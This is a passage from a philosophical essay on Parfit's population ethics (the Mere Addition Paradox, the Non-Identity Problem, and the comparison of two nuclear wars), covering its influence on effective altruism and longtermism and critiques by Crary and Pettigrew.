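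On Parfit's view, someone can give up the belief that B is worse than A without accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, because populations need not be fully comparable (p. 431). Repeating the argument gives 4,000 people at 64, then 8,000 at about 51, and after twenty steps about a billion people at 1.2. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* points out, this reasoning assumes full comparability. Suppose a novelist and a poet are candidates for a prize, and neither is worse than the other. A second poet may be slightly better than the first and still be neither better nor worse than the novelist. "Not worse than" is therefore not transitive. The argument shows only that B is not worse than A, and the next population, C, may be not worse than B but still worse than A.

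Going further requires claiming that mere addition makes an outcome better, or at least exactly as good. B would then be better than A, C better than B, and so on to the end, because "better than" is transitive.

Parfit thinks another argument reaches a similar conclusion without this claim. In its most vivid form, the populations live one after another (pp. 438–41). Ten billion people live at any time. In one future, humanity flourishes for two thousand years and then the Sun destroys it. In another, people live even better for those two thousand years, and their descendants survive for many thousands more in caves, with poor lives that are still worth living. It is hard to believe that the future with the caves is worse. But it would be better still if the people on the surface gave up a little so that some of those in the caves gained much more. Enough such changes would leave everyone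 only slightly better off than the people in the caves had been.

Parfit never found a Theory X that solved the Non-Identity Problem and the paradox and also avoided the Repugnant and Absurd Conclusions, but he believed that others could find one (p. 443). Until then, he advised concealing the Non-Identity Problem from officials who decide about nuclear energy, since they would probably choose better if they believed that a future disaster would be worse for its victims (pp. 451–2).

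### Replies, and Parfit's change of mind

Adams proposed two thresholds. Once enough people are alive, adding more at the same average level of welfare does not make things better. If average welfare is not too low, adding more people at that level, with the same small proportion who suffer, does not make things worse. These principles avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and the absurd result about suffering. They also support Williams on the Asymmetry, because a happy child would only add to a number that is already high enough, while a wretched child would make the distribution of welfare worse.

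Adams used Parfit's own point about rough comparability against the Mere Addition Paradox. Parfit gets from A+ to B through a version of B whose two halves never meet, and assumes that this divided population is exactly as good as a united one. Adams saw no reason to assume this. If the two are only roughly comparable, the argument does not show that B is no worse than A. This is a good reply to the argument as Parfit states it, but it does not help anyone who thinks that the divided population is also worse than A. The thresholds do not obviously help with the caves either, since the number of people alive at any time is the same in every future.

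Adams doubted that anyone can rank whole futures with entirely different people in them. He suggested instead that we owe loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project that includes science, the arts and the search for a more just society. That loyalty would give us a reason to object to Depletion even if it is worse for no one.

Near the end of his life, Parfit said at the effective altruism conference EAGxOxford that he had made "a serious mistake" about the non-identity problem. He had thought it required an impersonal principle like Q. He now appealed to a Wide Person-Affecting Principle, on which one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, even if it is worse for no one. If a woman conceives now, her child will live to 40, and if she waits two months, she will have a different child who will live to 80. Conceiving now is not worse for the child she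 has, but it gives that child a smaller benefit than waiting would give the other child.

Parfit argued that narrower principles, which count only what is worse for someone, lead to contradictions. Suppose there are three possible outcomes:

- Tom lives to 60 and Dick to 80.
- Tom lives to 80 and Harry to 60.
- Dick lives to 60 and Harry to 80.

Each outcome is worse than the next for the one person who exists in both, and the last is worse than the first for Dick. A narrow principle therefore implies that each outcome is worse than the next, in a circle, although they are clearly equally good.

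This change matters for the book as a whole, because Parfit had called the conclusions of Part Four impersonal "in the clearest and strongest sense" (p. 447). If the wide principle works, the Non-Identity Problem no longer supports that claim. But the wide principle does not supply Theory X. A version that only adds up the benefits to everyone who exists leads back to the Repugnant Conclusion.

Other philosophers have come to doubt that a theory must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), a statement with 29 signatories, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues agreed that a theory may imply it and still be adequate. Some of them accept the conclusion, while others think intuitions about it are unreliable because nobody can really grasp such large numbers or easily imagine how tiny values add up. They also quote a late paper in which Parfit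 conceded that an implausible conclusion is not enough to defeat a strong argument. In a discussion of the forum post *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for* (2021), a reader fairly asked how anyone knew that thirty equally prominent people would not sign the opposite statement, though this does not answer the argument about large numbers.

The search for a theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion continues. Some theories that avoid it imply the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding a few miserable people can be better than adding many people whose lives are worth living. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) tries to avoid both within the standard axioms of population economics. *Eigenism* (2026), a proposed ethics for humans and AI systems, gives new people less weight when they add little distinctive information to an existing community. If M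 barely happy strangers join a community of N members, their contribution depends on the fraction M/(N + M), which never exceeds 1 however large M becomes. This stops the strangers from outweighing the community, but it leaves Parfit's question of whether the limit should also apply to suffering. If it does, the suffering of miserable strangers counts for too little, and if it does not, the absurd result about large populations may return.

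### Peace, and two kinds of nuclear war

In the last pages of the book, Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone (pp. 453–4). He says most people think the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater.

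His reason is that nearly all of civilised history may still lie ahead. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. If 1 per cent of people survived, they could rebuild, but if nobody survived, all of that future history would be lost.

Parfit says that two different groups could agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count the lost happiness. Others, who see little value in the mere sum of happiness, would count the lost achievements in science and the arts and the lost progress towards a just world. The second argument matters because it does not require Theory X, or any moral reason to create happy people. Williams could have accepted it while keeping the Asymmetry, and it is close to Adams's idea of a shared human project.

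### From the book to a movement

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started one of its earliest organisations, Giving What We Can, in Oxford, to persuade people to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Parfit had been one of Ord's doctoral supervisors. But the direct inspiration was Peter Singer's work on what rich people owe to the poor, and Edmonds calls Singer the movement's father and Parfit its grandfather. He also reports an office joke that everyone who came to work for Giving What We Can had to own a copy of *Reasons and Persons*, and that some people kept one at home and another at work.

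Parfit did not sign the organisation's pledge until 2014, after arguing over the wording. He disliked the word "giving" because it implied that rich people were entitled to their money. He objected mainly that the pledge covered only global poverty, because he wanted donors to be able to support work on threats to humanity's future as well. The organisation eventually rewrote the pledge. Edmonds credits him with helping to shift the movement's focus towards the long term. A profile of Parfit on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, adds that the comparison of the two wars led many effective altruists to work on extinction risk.

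Parfit never stopped caring about poverty. At the Oxford Union in 2015, he called it the greatest moral problem rich people were likely to face. In his later talk at EAGxOxford, he again said that the world's poorest people had a stronger moral claim to some of the wealth of the rich than the rich themselves did. But he thought that what "now matters most" was how people respond to risks to humanity's survival.

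### What longtermists added

*Reasons and Persons* already contains much of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Parfit wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in history (p. 351), and he rejected economists' practice of giving less weight to later harms simply because they are later. He pointed out that discounting at 5 per cent a year makes a billion deaths five centuries from now matter less than a single death next year (p. 357).

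But whether to spend money on preventing extinction depends not only on how bad extinction would be, but also on how likely it is, how much anyone can do about it, and what else the money could achieve. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill supplied this part of the argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They argued that, in the most important choices people now face, the best options are those that are best for the far future. One of their examples is AI, since advanced systems might take control from humanity or help to entrench a bad regime for a very long time. They supposed that a billion dollars, spent well, could lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 per cent. Even on their most restricted estimate, of a hundred trillion future lives, this would save a billion lives in expectation, or one for every dollar.

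Parfit argued in Part One that very small chances can matter when the stakes are high enough, so he would probably have had some sympathy with this reasoning. But the book offers no such estimates, and does not argue that people should usually base their present decisions on the far future. The strong view depends on whether anyone can predict effects so small and so distant, and neither the Non-Identity Problem nor the comparison of the two wars helps answer that question.

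### Two lines of criticism

Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, traces the movement's theory to Parfit's book and rejects the whole approach. She argues that philosophers who add up welfare from a detached standpoint cannot see the injustices that cause much of the world's suffering, because understanding these takes history and politics. Longtermists, she says, then let the number of possible future people outweigh present misery. They rank AI and engineered pathogens above climate change, which is already killing people, because climate change seems less likely to kill everyone. Crary also thinks this outlook appeals to rich donors because it leaves the sources of their wealth unchallenged.

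Crary's objection about drowning out the present is serious against the strong view, on which an enormous future can outweigh almost anything. It has less force against Parfit, who used global warming as an example of a great wrong that many people commit together. Crary also says that the puzzles of population ethics arise only for people who accept its abstract method, and that philosophers should dissolve them instead of solving them. This does not work for the Non-Identity Problem, because environmental movements also say that today's polluters are harming future generations, and the facts about conception make that claim just as hard for them to explain as for a utilitarian.

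Richard Pettigrew accepts longtermists' values for the sake of argument and questions how they handle risk. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), he points out that a long future might be miserable. Suppose that extinction has a value of 0, a long happy future 100 and a long miserable one −100, and that survival has a 70 per cent chance of leading to the happy one. The expected value of survival is then 40, so an ordinary longtermist would try to prevent extinction. But a risk-averse person may reasonably give more weight to the worst case. One way is to take the value of the worst outcome and add the possible gain multiplied by the square of its probability. Survival then has a value of −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, which is lower than extinction's 0. Pettigrew does not recommend extinction, but he leaves open whether the longtermists' values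 are at fault or whether they should accept the result.

A longtermist can reply that moral choices should follow expected value, but many people think that some aversion to risk is reasonable. A better reply is that the argument gives longtermists a reason to work on how good the future will be. In the same example, raising the chance of a happy future from 70 to 75 per cent raises the score for survival from −2 to 12.5. Greaves and MacAskill already count this kind of work as longtermist. The drawback of this reply is that it makes preventing extinction worth doing only if the future is likely enough to go well. Parfit thought that past suffering might have outweighed past happiness, and his hopes for humanity's survival rested on the belief that later generations could do much better.
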